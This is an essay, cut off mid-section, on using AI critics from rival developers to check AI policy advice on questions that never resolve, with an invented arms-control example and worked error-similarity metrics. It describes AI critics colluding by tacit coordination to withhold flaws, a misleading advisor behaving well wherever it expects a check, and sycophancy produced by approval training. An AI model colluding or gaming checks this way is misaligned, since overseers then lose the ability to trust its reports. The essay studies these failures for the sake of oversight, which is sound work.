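# Using rival AI models to criticise AI advice on questions that never resolve

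## What an unresolved question is, and why rival AI critics are consulted

Criticism by rival AI models is a proposed safeguard for people who take advice from AI. One model writes a recommendation, and models from other developers or training runs look for flaws in it. The safeguard matters most on questions of policy, strategy and research direction, where often no later event shows whether the advice was right.

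Governments already take such advice. Dunn (2026), in *The silent coup*, drew on dozens of interviews with British officials, advisers, technologists and MPs, and reported that an act of parliament contains text from a large language model (LLM), the kind of software behind ChatGPT. Ulf Kristersson, the Swedish prime minister, consults both ChatGPT and LeChat, a French service from a different developer, according to Min (2025) in *Sweden’s prime minister uses ChatGPT. How else are governments using chatbots?* Kristersson often wants a "second opinion", and his questions include whether his government should "think the complete opposite". A panel of critics extends this practice by having other models criticise one model's advice.

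In an invented case, a government asks an AI model how to respond to the international race to build larger AI systems. The model recommends offering rival states a two-year mutual limit on the largest AI training runs (a training run is the long computation, on thousands of specialised chips, that produces a model). Before ministers decide, officials give the recommendation to three models from three other developers and instruct each one to argue against it.

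The model that produced the recommendation is the advisor. Each of the other three is a critic, an AI model assigned to find flaws in the advisor's recommendation. The critics of one piece of advice form a panel. This panel is mixed because its critics come from different developers. Critics from different training runs would also make it mixed. The judge is the person or model that decides which side of an exchange is right, here perhaps a senior official. Ground truth is an independently established correct answer that someone can score a judgement against, such as the product of two numbers. The two-year limit has no ground truth, so it is an unresolved question, meaning that no event, measurement or proof will show the right answer in time for anyone to use it, or ever.

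Several models can work together without forming a mixed panel or criticising anything. The UK Department for Transport sorts public replies to consultations into themes with a tool that accepts a classification only when a majority of LLMs agree on it. According to Computer Weekly's *Department for Transport shows how its AI system avoids bias*, the tool uses Google's Gemini models, so the models apparently share a developer. Their task is also easier than that of the three critics, because a person can read a reply and check whether the theme fits.

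Researchers who test AI advisors sometimes use a substitute for ground truth. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) reports a test of six models on real bills from the Romanian parliament, with the official explanatory memoranda as the correct answers. A high score means that a model's reasoning resembles the official case for a bill, whether or not the bill was a good idea.

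### Three ways a question fails to resolve

Sometimes the outcome of a decision is known too late to help anyone make it. In 2014 the UK Ministry of Justice split the probation service in two and handed low- and medium-risk cases to 21 private companies, which it paid by results. The question was whether this would reduce reoffending. Gilbert (2026) recounts in *How AI can transform policymaking* that reoffending data take two years to arrive and nobody can attribute them to a single provider. The ministry had forecast £10.4 billion in economic benefit. The eventual results gave only a partial answer. The share of offenders who reoffended fell slightly, but the number of reoffences per reoffender rose by 22%, and ending the contracts early cost a further £467 million. Risks to human survival are a more extreme case. *Improving judgments of existential risk* (2022) describes them as a domain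 with "slow accuracy feedback and elusive proxies for long-run outcomes".

Other questions never resolve because nobody tries the alternative. For example, nobody can observe how many lives a mask mandate would have saved in a place that never imposed one. Comparison with places that did impose one is of limited help, because governments tend to impose mandates when infections are already rising. The blog post *Mantic Monday 11/15* uses mask mandates to explain *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021), which classes such questions as "unanswerable" and proposes rewarding forecasters for predicting one another's forecasts. In one of the paper's studies, forecasters rewarded this way were as accurate as forecasters scored on real outcomes. This is encouraging, though the study could only show it on questions that did resolve.

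Some questions depend on values. In April 2022 the same Ministry of Justice told prison staff across England and Wales to stop calling prisoners "residents". Government sources argued that soft language had damaged public confidence in the justice system. Gilbert could find no polling on the point, and no clean causal study showing that the word "resident" reduces reoffending. Even with both, ministers would still have to decide how much public confidence to give up for how much rehabilitation, and no measurement can settle that. In *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning*, Rittel and Webber (1973) called problems of social policy "wicked", in contrast to the "tame" problems of science, partly because a pluralistic society has no objective definition of equity. On their view policies "cannot be meaningfully correct or false". That seems about right for the choice of what prison is for,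 but it is probably too strong for the probation contracts, which paid for a result that nobody could measure and were a mistake on almost any set of values.

The two-year limit has all of these problems. If rival states sign, it may not be clear until years after the limit expires whether the dangers it is meant to avert will appear. If the government never makes the offer, nobody learns whether the rivals would have accepted. Two ministers who agree on every forecast can still disagree about the offer, because one puts more weight on avoiding a catastrophe and the other on keeping a national lead.

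### Why the ordinary checks fail

Guidance for officials who use LLMs assumes that somebody can check the output. Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha (2026), in *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models*, tell policymakers to treat LLM output as plausible but unverified, check it against original sources and test it through human expertise. An official can use sources to check some parts of a recommendation, such as whether a treaty exists and contains the clause the advisor relies on. But the claim that the government should offer a two-year limit has no source to check it against, so testing it depends on human expertise.

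People improve their judgement by trying something, watching what happens and adjusting, but unresolved questions provide hardly any of this feedback. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note about AI safety research, suggests that some kinds of work may offer no safe way of getting it, because the most direct test of an idea is to put it fully into effect. Social policy has a similar difficulty. According to the encyclopedia entry *Wicked problem*, Rittel and Webber held that wicked problems have no immediate or ultimate test and that every attempt at a solution is a "one-shot operation". A government cannot offer the limit twenty times and keep the version that worked. If the AI advisor's recommendation is bad, its developer also gets no result that could be used to train a better model.

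Even when a question never resolves, an AI model's advice can still get feedback in the form of approval. Developers commonly shape LLMs by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate answers and the training pushes the model towards the kind they rate highly. This works well when the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one, but otherwise the ratings measure how good an answer looks. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports an experiment in which RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect rating to more than 80%, an increase of 48%. On one of the benchmarks, the same training also substantially raised the frequency of all four kinds of misleading language that the researchers counted: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) warns that sycophancy,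 the tendency to agree with the user, can validate incorrect decisions. For example, a minister who reveals a preference for arms-control deals may get advice that just gives reasons for that preference.

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, May 2026), by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, calls work of this sort "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", defined as "tasks without clear evaluation criteria, for which human judgement is systematically flawed". A task has to meet both conditions. Checking a mathematical proof is what the paper calls a crisp task, because success is verifiable and experts agree on it. Deciding whether a photograph contains a bus is fuzzy, because nobody can quite specify the criteria, but people do it reliably. Judging what a body of research implies is fuzzy, and people have often done it badly. For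 example, most nineteenth-century physicists accepted a luminiferous aether, a medium supposed to carry light, until experiment and then relativity forced them to drop it.

That example also shows that a hard-to-supervise task can involve a question that eventually resolves, as the aether question did, whereas the question of the two-year limit will not. Bowkis and colleagues wrote about alignment research (work on making AI systems behave as intended), but one step in their argument applies directly here. Training on approval removes the errors that reviewers notice, so the remaining errors tend to be the ones reviewers are least likely to catch. When an official reads the advisor's memo and finds nothing wrong, that is therefore weaker evidence that the memo is sound than it seems.

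### What a rival model is supposed to add

An official alone with the advisor is in what researchers call a consultancy, in which one model argues for one answer to a judge, who may ask it questions. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, observe that most people who have to accept or reject an AI answer are in this position. Experimenters compare consultancy with debate, in which two models argue for opposing answers and the judge picks the winner. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had people judge claims about unfamiliar science and technology. Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while under consultancy it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which is no real change. Every one of those claims had a known answer. Both debaters were also the same model, Claude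 Opus 4.5, and the researchers had to make each one keep to a consistent line because the two might otherwise have drifted into a shared position. The experiment is therefore evidence for adding an opponent, but it did not test what using a rival model as the opponent adds.

Each of the three critics in the example attacks the limit without having to defend another policy, which is slightly different from debating. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) uses a similar role and describes its critic as closer to a verifier than an advocate. The difference matters because an official judging the criticisms could accept every objection to the limit and still not know what the government should do instead.

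The argument for consulting a rival model is that it can find flaws and has no stake in hiding them. It plausibly can find them, since Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which a model's critiques helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed. Critics can also sometimes identify a flaw without knowing the outcome. In the probation case, the decisive flaw was visible on paper, and Gilbert holds that anybody working in the field could have explained it beforehand.

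A model's stake is anything in its training or instructions that rewards it for concealing a flaw. Training on approval may give the advisor a stake, because visible flaws lower its rating. Asking the advisor to criticise itself is a weak remedy because, as Zhang and colleagues note, self-correction on request is unreliable without outside feedback, and LLM judges tend to favour text they wrote themselves. It is less clear how readily models exploit a stake. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) reports a test of eight models in a game from economics, in which an informed sender advises a receiver whose preferences differ from its own. By default, the models reported the true state plus their own bias, a constant offset that a receiver who knows about it can subtract. The most capable models could work out the vaguer message that the theory predicts, but in that game vagueness usually left the sender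 worse off. The test does not show what these models would do when vagueness benefits the sender, as the paper's conclusion acknowledges, and vagueness often does benefit those advising ministers.

A rival critic may also have a stake, because the two-year limit would bind the company that built it. A developer planning the largest training runs might have shaped its model to give answers that oppose such limits, or answers that support them in order to sound responsible.

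### Correlated errors and collusion

A rival may lack the skill to see a flaw, or it may have a reason not to report one. Each of these failures becomes a threat when it affects the whole panel.

Correlated errors are mistakes that two models make together more often than chance would produce, and they can arise without intent. Bowkis and colleagues trace them, among AI research agents, to shared weights (the numbers that training sets inside a model), shared architectures and data, and the pressures of a common training process. Rival developers do not normally share weights, but they train their models on much of the same public text. A panel has a shared blind spot if all its critics miss a class of flaws for a common reason. Critics collude when they act together against the interest of the person who asked for criticism. They may do so by agreement or by tacit coordination, where each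 behaves as it expects the others to behave, without communicating.

Suppose a state can get around the limit by splitting one very large training run into several smaller ones, each below the threshold, and combining the results. The three critics return many pages of objections, but none mentions this loophole. The officials would read the same pages whether the critics missed it or withheld it. The critics may have missed it because all three learned from the same literature on arms control, in which inspectors count missiles and other large objects that are hard to divide. Or they may have withheld it because their training left each of them favouring the limit and each expected the others to go easy on it.

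Evidence that bears on one explanation may not bear on the other. If the officials test the critics on questions with known answers and find that they rarely get the same ones wrong, that is reassuring about correlated errors, at least on questions of that type. It is nearly worthless as evidence against collusion, because the test gave the critics nothing to collude about, and models with different weaknesses can still push for the same answer when a question touches something they all favour. Running each critic on a separate machine with no channel to the others makes an agreement during the review very hard, but it does less to prevent tacit coordination, which needs no channel. It does nothing about correlated errors, since models that have never communicated can have learned the same mistake from the same text.

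Finding that the critics share many errors is not evidence of collusion, and proof of collusion would not show that they share blind spots, because a critic that withholds an objection has seen the flaw. The two problems also need different remedies. Replacing one critic with a model trained on different data may reveal the hole in the limit if the critics shared a blind spot, but if they colluded, it helps only if the new model has no reason of its own to join in.

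## Preparing the advice so that critics can attack it

The three critics are more likely to find the loophole in the two-year limit if the memo states the assumption that the loophole violates. Advice in ordinary prose often leaves such assumptions out, and can mix a fact, a forecast and a preference in a single sentence. The officials should therefore rewrite the memo as a list of separate claims before sending it to the panel, and note beside each claim whether anybody can check it, and by when.

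### Breaking a recommendation into claims

Engineers do something similar when they write a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, by the alignment team of the UK AI Security Institute, begins with one claim about an AI system and divides it into subclaims, then divides those again, until every branch ends in evidence. The officials can work backwards from the advisor's conclusion in the same way. They ask what would have to be true for the conclusion to be right, and they stop dividing when they reach something that a person can look up, wait for or decide. Many branches of policy advice will not end in evidence, so the officials also label each claim by type:

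- A checkable fact has a source today.
- A forecast with a near date resolves before the decision, or soon enough afterwards to change it.
- A conditional forecast resolves only if somebody takes the action it depends on.
- A causal claim about an untried alternative compares what happens with what would have happened otherwise.
- A value weight states how much of one good to give up for another.
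- The final judgement combines the rest into a recommendation.

The memo on the two-year limit might yield these nine claims:

| | Claim | Type | Who can check it, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The arms-control treaty that the memo cites lets inspectors enter sites at short notice. | Checkable fact | Anyone, now, from the treaty text |
| 2 | Every training run above the proposed threshold has so far taken place at a single site. | Checkable fact | Officials, now, as far as developers disclose their runs |
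| 3 | A developer in a rival state will announce a run above the threshold within three months. | Forecast with a near date | Anyone, in three months |
| 4 | If the government makes the offer, at least two rival states will sign within a year. | Conditional forecast | Anyone, a year after the offer; nobody, if there is no offer |
| 5 | If they sign, inspectors will detect any run above the threshold within a month. | Conditional forecast | Inspectors, during the two years, but only for breaches that come to light |
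| 6 | Without a limit, competition will lead developers to shorten their safety tests. | Causal claim about an untried alternative | Nobody, if the limit goes ahead |
| 7 | The limit will reduce the risk of catastrophe more than licensing large runs at home would. | Causal claim about an untried alternative | Nobody, ever |
| 8 | A lower risk of catastrophe is worth losing part of the national lead. | Value weight | Nobody; ministers decide |
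| 9 | The government should offer the limit now. | Final judgement | Nobody, ever |

The forecasts needed some rewriting. The memo probably said that rivals were "likely to be receptive", which no event could contradict. Phrases such as "at least two" and "within a year" give a critic something definite to attack. Even a well-worded forecast can be a one-sided test. A breach that inspectors miss leaves no record, so two years without a recorded breach would be consistent with a limit that worked or one that everybody evaded.

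Only the first three claims can resolve before ministers decide, and only if ministers can wait three months. These claims also matter least. If the treaty's inspection clause is weaker than the memo suggests, the officials can draft a stronger one. But if licensing at home would reduce the risk just as much, most of the case for the offer is gone. It helps to write beside each claim what would happen to the recommendation if the claim were false.

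A model can draft the list, but the existing tools for extracting claims are built for fact-checkers, who don't need judgements. Claimify, the tool in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025), goes through a text sentence by sentence, excluding sentences with no verifiable content and rewriting mixed ones to keep only the verifiable part. It would presumably reduce "the inspection clause, in force for thirty years, is a sound model for the limit" to the claim that the clause has been in force for thirty years, and drop the judgement. *Fact in Fragments* (2025) warns that fixed schemes for splitting claims also accumulate errors, because they do not adapt to context or to how finely a claim needs dividing.

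Tracing claims to their sources is also difficult. In the AI-written reports that *DEER* (2025) examined, only 62.5% of the verifiable claims had an explicit citation. The University of Washington's *Ground truth is a process, not a dataset* adds that one sentence in such a report may draw on several sources, or make a comparison that none of them makes. The officials should therefore ask the advisor for the source of every factual claim, and someone else should check the finished list against the memo for omissions.

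### Evaluating the output and evaluating the process

Nobody can check most of the list directly, so the officials need some other reason to believe or doubt it. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (Carlsmith, 2025) distinguishes output-focused evaluation, which examines the work itself, from process-focused evaluation, which examines whatever produced it. To judge whether a string theory textbook is accurate, for example, a reader could examine the book or examine the professors who wrote it and how they worked. Most real evaluation mixes the two, and the process matters more as the output becomes harder to judge.

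Carlsmith points out that people who judge a human colleague's research often have good evidence that the colleague is honestly trying to get it right. Such evidence is harder to get for an AI model. He treats this as a problem of generalisation, in which researchers must use a model's behaviour on tasks where people can check its output to predict its behaviour on tasks where they cannot. Researchers can study this by testing the model's behaviour or examining its internal workings. *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* earlier drew a similar distinction for tasks such as long-range forecasting and policy decisions.

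For the two-year limit, process-focused evaluation would mean checking how often the advisor has been right about treaty texts and three-month forecasts, and having officials use that record to decide how far to trust its comparison with licensing. An advisor that is deliberately misleading them can get around this by behaving well wherever it expects a check. Even an honest advisor may be excellent at reading treaties but a poor judge of what rival governments want. The essay under discussion concedes that the right ways of reasoning may differ between verifiable and unverifiable domains, and a reader's comment on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, takes up this point.

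Carlsmith also sorts fields by the tools available for evaluating work in them. In "number go up" domains, a single metric measures success. In normal science, evaluators have to interpret results, but they can run further experiments and use formal methods such as mathematical proof. In conceptual research, they can only think and argue, and they never get to see the answer. His main examples are philosophy, futurism and some political debate. The definition depends on how work is evaluated, not on the kind of thinking involved, so relativity does not count because physicists could test its predictions.

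He thinks humanity has a fairly weak record of evaluating conceptual research. Experiments and formal methods settle arguments in science, and he notes that sciences seem to get weaker as they lose these tools. Economists, for example, often cannot run controlled experiments, and neuroscientists have limited access to the brain. Philosophy and futurism mostly have neither tool, and their disagreements are more widespread, more persistent and harder to resolve than those in science. *Please, Don’t Roll Your Own Metaethics* describes the same difficulty for critics of a philosophical position, who can usually show only that it implies something counterintuitive or at odds with other popular ideas. An opponent can simply accept the implication.

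Carlsmith thinks that evaluation by thought alone has some value and that philosophy and ethics have made some progress. But his account makes the ministers' position look worse than the table does. He counts research as conceptual if it can't be tested before somebody has to evaluate it. By that standard, the forecast that two rivals will sign within a year is conceptual for ministers who must decide this month, even though it will eventually resolve.

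### Whether there is an answer to find

Persistent disagreement could mean that the answer is very hard to reach, or that there is no answer. The online discussion of the debate-based safety case was partly about this question. One participant worried that human philosophy depends heavily on the path it takes. People accept wrong arguments and then nobody can change their minds, as the long split between analytic and continental philosophy may illustrate. In his view, people can probably make progress if left to themselves, but the process is fragile and would not withstand much pressure from AI systems that optimise their arguments to persuade.

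Another participant replied that the discussion was mixing up two kinds of question. Some questions have a true answer that takes a lot of computation to find, which is a problem for technical subjects as much as for philosophy. Others have no true answer, and people have to deliberate about what they want. He put ethics and decision theory (the study of how to choose under uncertainty) in the second group and considered them a separate problem from making debate work. The first participant thought decision theory was far more confusing than this implied.

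If a question has an answer that just takes a lot of work to find, a critic's job is to find the mistake in the advice. More time, more evidence or a better critic should help, and when two critics contradict each other, at least one is wrong. If the question has no answer, a critic cannot show that a value weight is false, but it can show that the weight is hidden in the memo, that it conflicts with the government's commitments elsewhere, or that a slightly different weight would reverse the recommendation. Two critics can favour different weights without either being mistaken, and ministers should choose between those weights.

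A third contribution to the discussion suggested the more modest task of showing that a theory does not settle a question. This may be easier than finding the better theory that does, and it seems useful whichever side is right. Newtonian physics is wrong, but engineers can rely on it because they know roughly where it stops working. A critic of the two-year limit could argue, for example, that the advisor has applied ideas about verification from missile treaties to computation without any evidence that they hold there.

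The officials do not have to settle the general dispute, because they can decide for each claim whether it is a factual claim or a value judgement. Whether two rivals would sign is a factual question, even if it is hard to answer in advance, while how much national lead to give up is a value judgement. The comparison with licensing is a causal claim, but "risk of catastrophe" may involve an unstated choice about which catastrophes count. If the officials label a factual claim as a value judgement, they exempt it from criticism. If they make the opposite mistake, the advisor's preferences are treated as findings.

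### Penalising overconfidence

A critic that cannot show that a claim is false may still be able to show that the advisor's confidence in it is unjustified. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt et al., 2021) proposes standards for AI statements, centred on "negligent" falsehoods, which are statements that a current AI system should have recognised as unacceptably likely to be false. Evaluators can apply this standard to a forecast of next year's weather by comparing it with their own estimate from past records. But on some questions, such as how minimum wages affect employment, well-informed people are confident of opposite answers and neither side is making an obvious error. For questions that evaluators do not know how to settle, the paper proposes treating overconfident statements as negligent and allowing any statement that is sufficiently unconfident.

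Under this standard, the advisor could not state as fact that the limit will reduce risk more than licensing would. It could write that the limit seems likely to do so, that many specialists disagree, and that the comparison relies on experience with weapons treaties. Adding a probability would not be enough. Evans and colleagues distinguish probabilistic claims from unconfident ones, and give the example of somebody who has considered all the evidence and finds God exactly 72% likely to exist. The speaker is unsure whether God exists but expresses no doubt about the estimate, which discourages the listener from looking further.

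The proposal also lets the advisor report what surveys of arms-control specialists found, and a critic can check that report even though nobody can observe whether the limit beats licensing. The advisor could still choose its surveys selectively, so Evans and colleagues rely on users to ask follow-up questions.

An advisor can escape this standard by hedging everything. Evans and colleagues foresee a world in which caveats surround every AI statement and people ignore them, as they ignore terms of service, though they expect users to prefer systems that hedge sparingly. That preference is not much help with a single memo. It is better to require a stated level of confidence for every claim, including the recommendation. If the advisor hedges heavily on the comparison with licensing and then recommends the limit without reservation, a critic can point out the inconsistency without knowing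 anything about arms control. The critic still has to judge how uncertain each question is, and may share the advisor's overconfidence.

### How the breakdown can mislead

Suppose that the critics attack the first six claims and all six survive. The loophole survives too. A state that splits a large run into parts below the threshold does nothing that inspectors would report, so the claim about inspectors stays true. What fails is the comparison with licensing, along with a step that appears nowhere in the table, from "no run exceeds the threshold" to "nobody can build the models that the limit is supposed to prevent". The safety case guards against this with a rule. Unless the subclaims logically imply the main claim, the author has to add a side-claim explaining why they are sufficient. Here the side-claim would be a tenth entry:

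10\. If no single run exceeds the threshold, no state can build a model of the kind that the limit is supposed to prevent.

A critic that reads this sentence can see the loophole directly. The safety case also warns that, in formal debate protocols, an argument can appear valid because a term changes meaning between subclaims. For example, "training run" might mean all the computation behind one model where the memo explains the danger, but one continuous computation where it describes inspections. A critic that examined only one claim would have no reason to notice the change, so every critic should see the whole list.

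The combining step can also go wrong even when every part is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten research papers that each provide evidence that a new AI system is safe. Together they look overwhelming, but the evidence is weaker if all ten rest on the same unproven assumption. The advisor might likewise cite rivals' past treaties, their officials' statements and their economic interests as three reasons to expect them to sign. If each reason has a 20% chance of being worthless and the three are independent, the chance that all are worthless is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. If all three depend on the assumption that rival governments control their own developers, it could be as high as 20%. The officials should therefore list shared assumptions as separate claims. This will not catch every dependence because, as Bowkis and colleagues note, a group of findings can be dependent even when no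 two are correlated.

Some judgements may not break down into separate claims. Carlsmith doubts that a giant team of average workers from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, could evaluate new work in string theory, however finely it was divided. According to the safety case, people may know some truths only through heuristics learned from many examples. A retired negotiator might be right that the offer will fail but unable to list claims that together establish this. The critics should therefore receive the original memo as well as the list, and be free to raise objections that match nothing on it.

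A list also makes it easy for critics to concentrate on the items that are easiest to check. Research suggests that AI reviewers of scientific papers are prone to this. *Mind the Blind Spots* (2025) compared their reviews with those of human experts and found that the models concentrated on technical validity and tended to overlook novelty and the choice of problem. According to *AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix* (2026), the latest models draw most of their criticism from the appendix because they treat the paper as one unit, whereas human reviewers weigh the main text and the appendix differently. The study did not examine whether those criticisms were valid, and many may have been. But correct objections to the treaty citation would be of little use to ministers if nobody had examined the comparison with licensing.

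Published scores may not reveal this tendency. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tests whether models detect objective errors with a definite location in the text, and leaves out significance and interpretive judgement because they generally lack a clear ground truth. It also raises the possibility that a blatant error draws a reviewer's attention away from a subtle one in the same paper, so the officials can check the memo themselves against the treaty text and the record of past training runs, and correct any mistakes before the panel sees it. They can then ask each critic to begin with the claims that would overturn the recommendation if false. Each objection could state which claim it attacks and whether the offer would still make sense if the objection were right.

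## Choosing critics: how similar the errors of different models are

The officials must now choose which models receive the memo and its list of claims. They planned to use three models from three developers, assuming that models from different companies make different mistakes. This is only partly true on questions with known answers, where models from rival companies often give the same wrong answer, and more accurate models tend to do so more often.

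### Measuring shared errors

Two models that each get half of a test right may fail on the same half or on opposite halves, so their scores do not reveal whether they share errors. Counting how often they agree is not enough either, because two excellent models agree on most questions simply by being right. Researchers have several ways around this, which a small invented test can illustrate. Models X and Y answer ten questions with four options each, and both get five right:

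| Question | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | A | B | C | D | A | B | C | D | A | B |
| Model X | A | B | C | D | A | D | A | B | C | A |
| Model Y | A | B | C | D | C | B | A | B | C | D |

The simplest measure comes from Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. It ignores every question that either model got right:

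agreement on errors = (questions with the same wrong answer) ÷ (questions both got wrong)

X and Y both failed questions 7 to 10 and gave the same wrong answer to three of them, so their agreement on errors is 3 ÷ 4, or 0.75. Two models that picked at random among the three wrong options would match a third of the time.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use all ten questions. Their measure, chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA), compares the observed agreement with what two unrelated models of the same accuracy would produce:

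CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

chance agreement = a₁ × a₂ + (1 − a₁) × (1 − a₂) × 1/(n − 1)

Here a₁ and a₂ are the two models' accuracies and n is the number of options. The first product is the chance that both models are right, and the rest is the chance that both choose the same wrong option. X and Y gave the same answer to seven questions out of ten, so their observed agreement is 0.7. Their chance agreement is 0.25 + 0.25 × 1/3, or 0.33, which makes CAPA (0.7 − 0.33) ÷ (1 − 0.33), or 0.55. A value of 0 means the models agree no more than unrelated ones would, and 1 is the maximum. The full version uses the probability each model gives to every option, so a model split 51 to 49 between two answers counts as close to one split 49 to 51. The simple version can be used when those probabilities are unavailable.

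Both measures treat all wrong options as equally tempting. If a question contains a trap, most models that fail it will choose the same wrong answer, and two of them can match without having anything special in common. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, correct for this by looking at how other models fail the same questions:

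wrong-answer agreement = (questions with the same wrong answer) ÷ (questions at least one got wrong)

expected agreement = w₁w₂ ÷ (w₁ + w₂ − w₁w₂) × h

corrected agreement = (wrong-answer agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

The error rates of the two models are w₁ and w₂, and h is how often two wrong answers from other models match. At least one of X and Y failed six questions, and they shared a wrong answer on three, so their agreement before correction is 0.5. To get the expected agreement, h is multiplied by the chance that both models are wrong when at least one is, here 0.25 ÷ 0.75, or 0.33. If other models' wrong answers match 60% of the time, the expected agreement is 0.2 and the corrected agreement is (0.5 − 0.2) ÷ 0.8, or about 0.38. Tieman and Markou sampled five answers per question from each model and compared every combination, but the principle is the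 same.

One pair of models scores 0.75, 0.55 or 0.38 on the same ten questions, depending on the measure, so nobody should compare figures from different studies. The corrected agreement is probably closest to what the officials need, because it counts only failures and allows for traps. Ten questions are also far too few. If Y had chosen B on question 9, the first measure would have dropped from 0.75 to 0.5.

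### What changing the developer achieves

Kim and colleagues used existing answers from two public leaderboards. The leaderboard of Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models, supplied answers from 349 models to 12,032 questions, most with ten options. Stanford's HELM leaderboard supplied answers from 71 models to 14,042 questions with four options. When both models in a pair were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on Hugging Face, against 13% expected by chance, and 60% of the time on HELM, against 33%. The rate was above chance for every pair on Hugging Face and for 97.5% of pairs on HELM. Tempting wrong options presumably account for part of the gap, since the chance figures assume that models choose at random among the wrong options.

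The researchers then estimated how much a shared developer raises agreement on errors when accuracy is held constant. The increase was 6.6 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2.2 on HELM. Going by the HELM figure, officials who replace one of two models from the same company with an equally accurate rival can expect agreement on errors to fall from about 62% to 60%. The Hugging Face data suggest a somewhat larger benefit from a mixed panel. A shared base architecture (the underlying design of the network) added another 7.6 points there, so changing both developer and architecture would lower agreement from about 54% to 40%, which is still three times the chance rate.

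Models from different developers can also make nearly identical errors. Google's Text Unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, were both wrong on about 22% of all the HELM questions, and they gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models. On these questions, a panel that included one of them would have gained almost nothing from adding the other, even though the two together would have looked like a varied panel.

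The paper's third test is a little closer to policy advice than exam questions are, because it asked for a judgement. Twenty models scored how well résumés matched job descriptions, and the researchers compared 450 of the scores with their own ratings. The models tended to differ from the human ratings in the same direction, with a correlation of about 0.65 for models from different companies. Whether two models came from the same company made no statistically clear difference. Since the human ratings were subjective, some of these shared "errors" may be reasonable disagreements with the raters. But the result suggests that a panel can lean one way on a matter of judgement even when its models come from different companies.

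All 71 HELM models date from 2024 or earlier, so a government would not choose any of them today. The study also found that more accurate models share more errors, which suggests that the errors of current models overlap more than these models' errors did. That is an extrapolation, because developers also train newer models differently.

### Accuracy and similarity

On HELM, accuracy affected agreement on errors much more than a shared developer did. When two models were each one standard deviation more accurate than average, their agreement was about 0.14 higher than an average pair's, roughly six times the effect of sharing a developer. On Hugging Face, the same difference in accuracy raised agreement by only about 0.05, slightly less than a shared developer did.

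Goel and colleagues found the same trend with their own measure, CAPA. They sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its band. CAPA rose with accuracy on both test sets. Since CAPA subtracts the agreement that comes from being right, accuracy alone does not explain the rise.

Some of this similarity has a fairly innocent explanation. A weak model may choose any wrong answer, while a strong one rules out the silly options and chooses the plausible one. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong answers may be closer to correct, and that more accurate models may prefer them. That is little comfort to the officials, who can find the silly mistakes in the memo themselves but need critics to find the plausible ones.

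Another part of Kim and colleagues' study suggests that being different is not a good enough reason to choose a weaker critic. Accuracy mattered more than variety in their simulated job market, where firms ranked applicants with AI scores. The best applicants were more likely to find jobs when firms used the latest model from each of five companies than when firms picked at random from all twenty models, even though the latest models were more alike.

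A weaker model may know things that a stronger one does not. Goel and colleagues tested this with weak-to-strong training, in which a small model labels the examples used to train a larger one. Across 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks, the larger model gained more when the two were less similar. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the gap in accuracy. The small model also got some questions right that the larger one still got wrong after training on the correct answers. When the larger model was trained on the small model's labels instead, it got 42% of these questions right. The experiment tested training rather than criticism, but it gives some reason to add a smaller model as an extra critic, as long as it does not replace a stronger one.

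### Critics that resemble the advisor

How closely each critic resembles the advisor matters at least as much as how closely the critics resemble one another. Three critics that resemble one another but not the advisor are partly redundant, though they can still catch its mistakes. If all three resemble the advisor, they may miss its mistakes.

Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the written answers of 39 models to 8,707 questions, without showing the judges the correct answers. Every judge gave higher scores to models whose errors resembled its own. The correlation between score and similarity averaged 0.84, and it remained between 0.35 and 0.65 after the researchers allowed for each model's accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B passed 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in its own family, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model scored 51% on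 the multiple-choice version of the test and the small Qwen model scored 41%.

A judge can produce this pattern without any loyalty. It marks an answer as correct when it would have given the same one, so it passes mistakes it shares. Kim and colleagues also observed the opposite problem, in which a judge underrates models that are more accurate than it is. It cannot give credit for a correct answer to a question it gets wrong itself. A critic much weaker than the advisor may therefore attack claims that are true.

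These models were marking answers right or wrong. A critic told to attack the advice might be less lenient, but instructions can't give it knowledge it lacks. If the officials use a model to judge the exchange, they should also check how similar it is to the advisor.

### Estimating similarity without an answer key

Tests with answer keys are expensive to build, so Tieman and Markou looked for a cheaper way to predict which models fail together. They studied 38 models, including 2026 releases such as GPT-5.6. Each model answered each of 100 open-ended prompts fifty times, and the researchers compared the answers by compressing them. A compression program shortens a file by exploiting repeated patterns. If answers from two models share patterns, they compress well together, so the distance between them is small.

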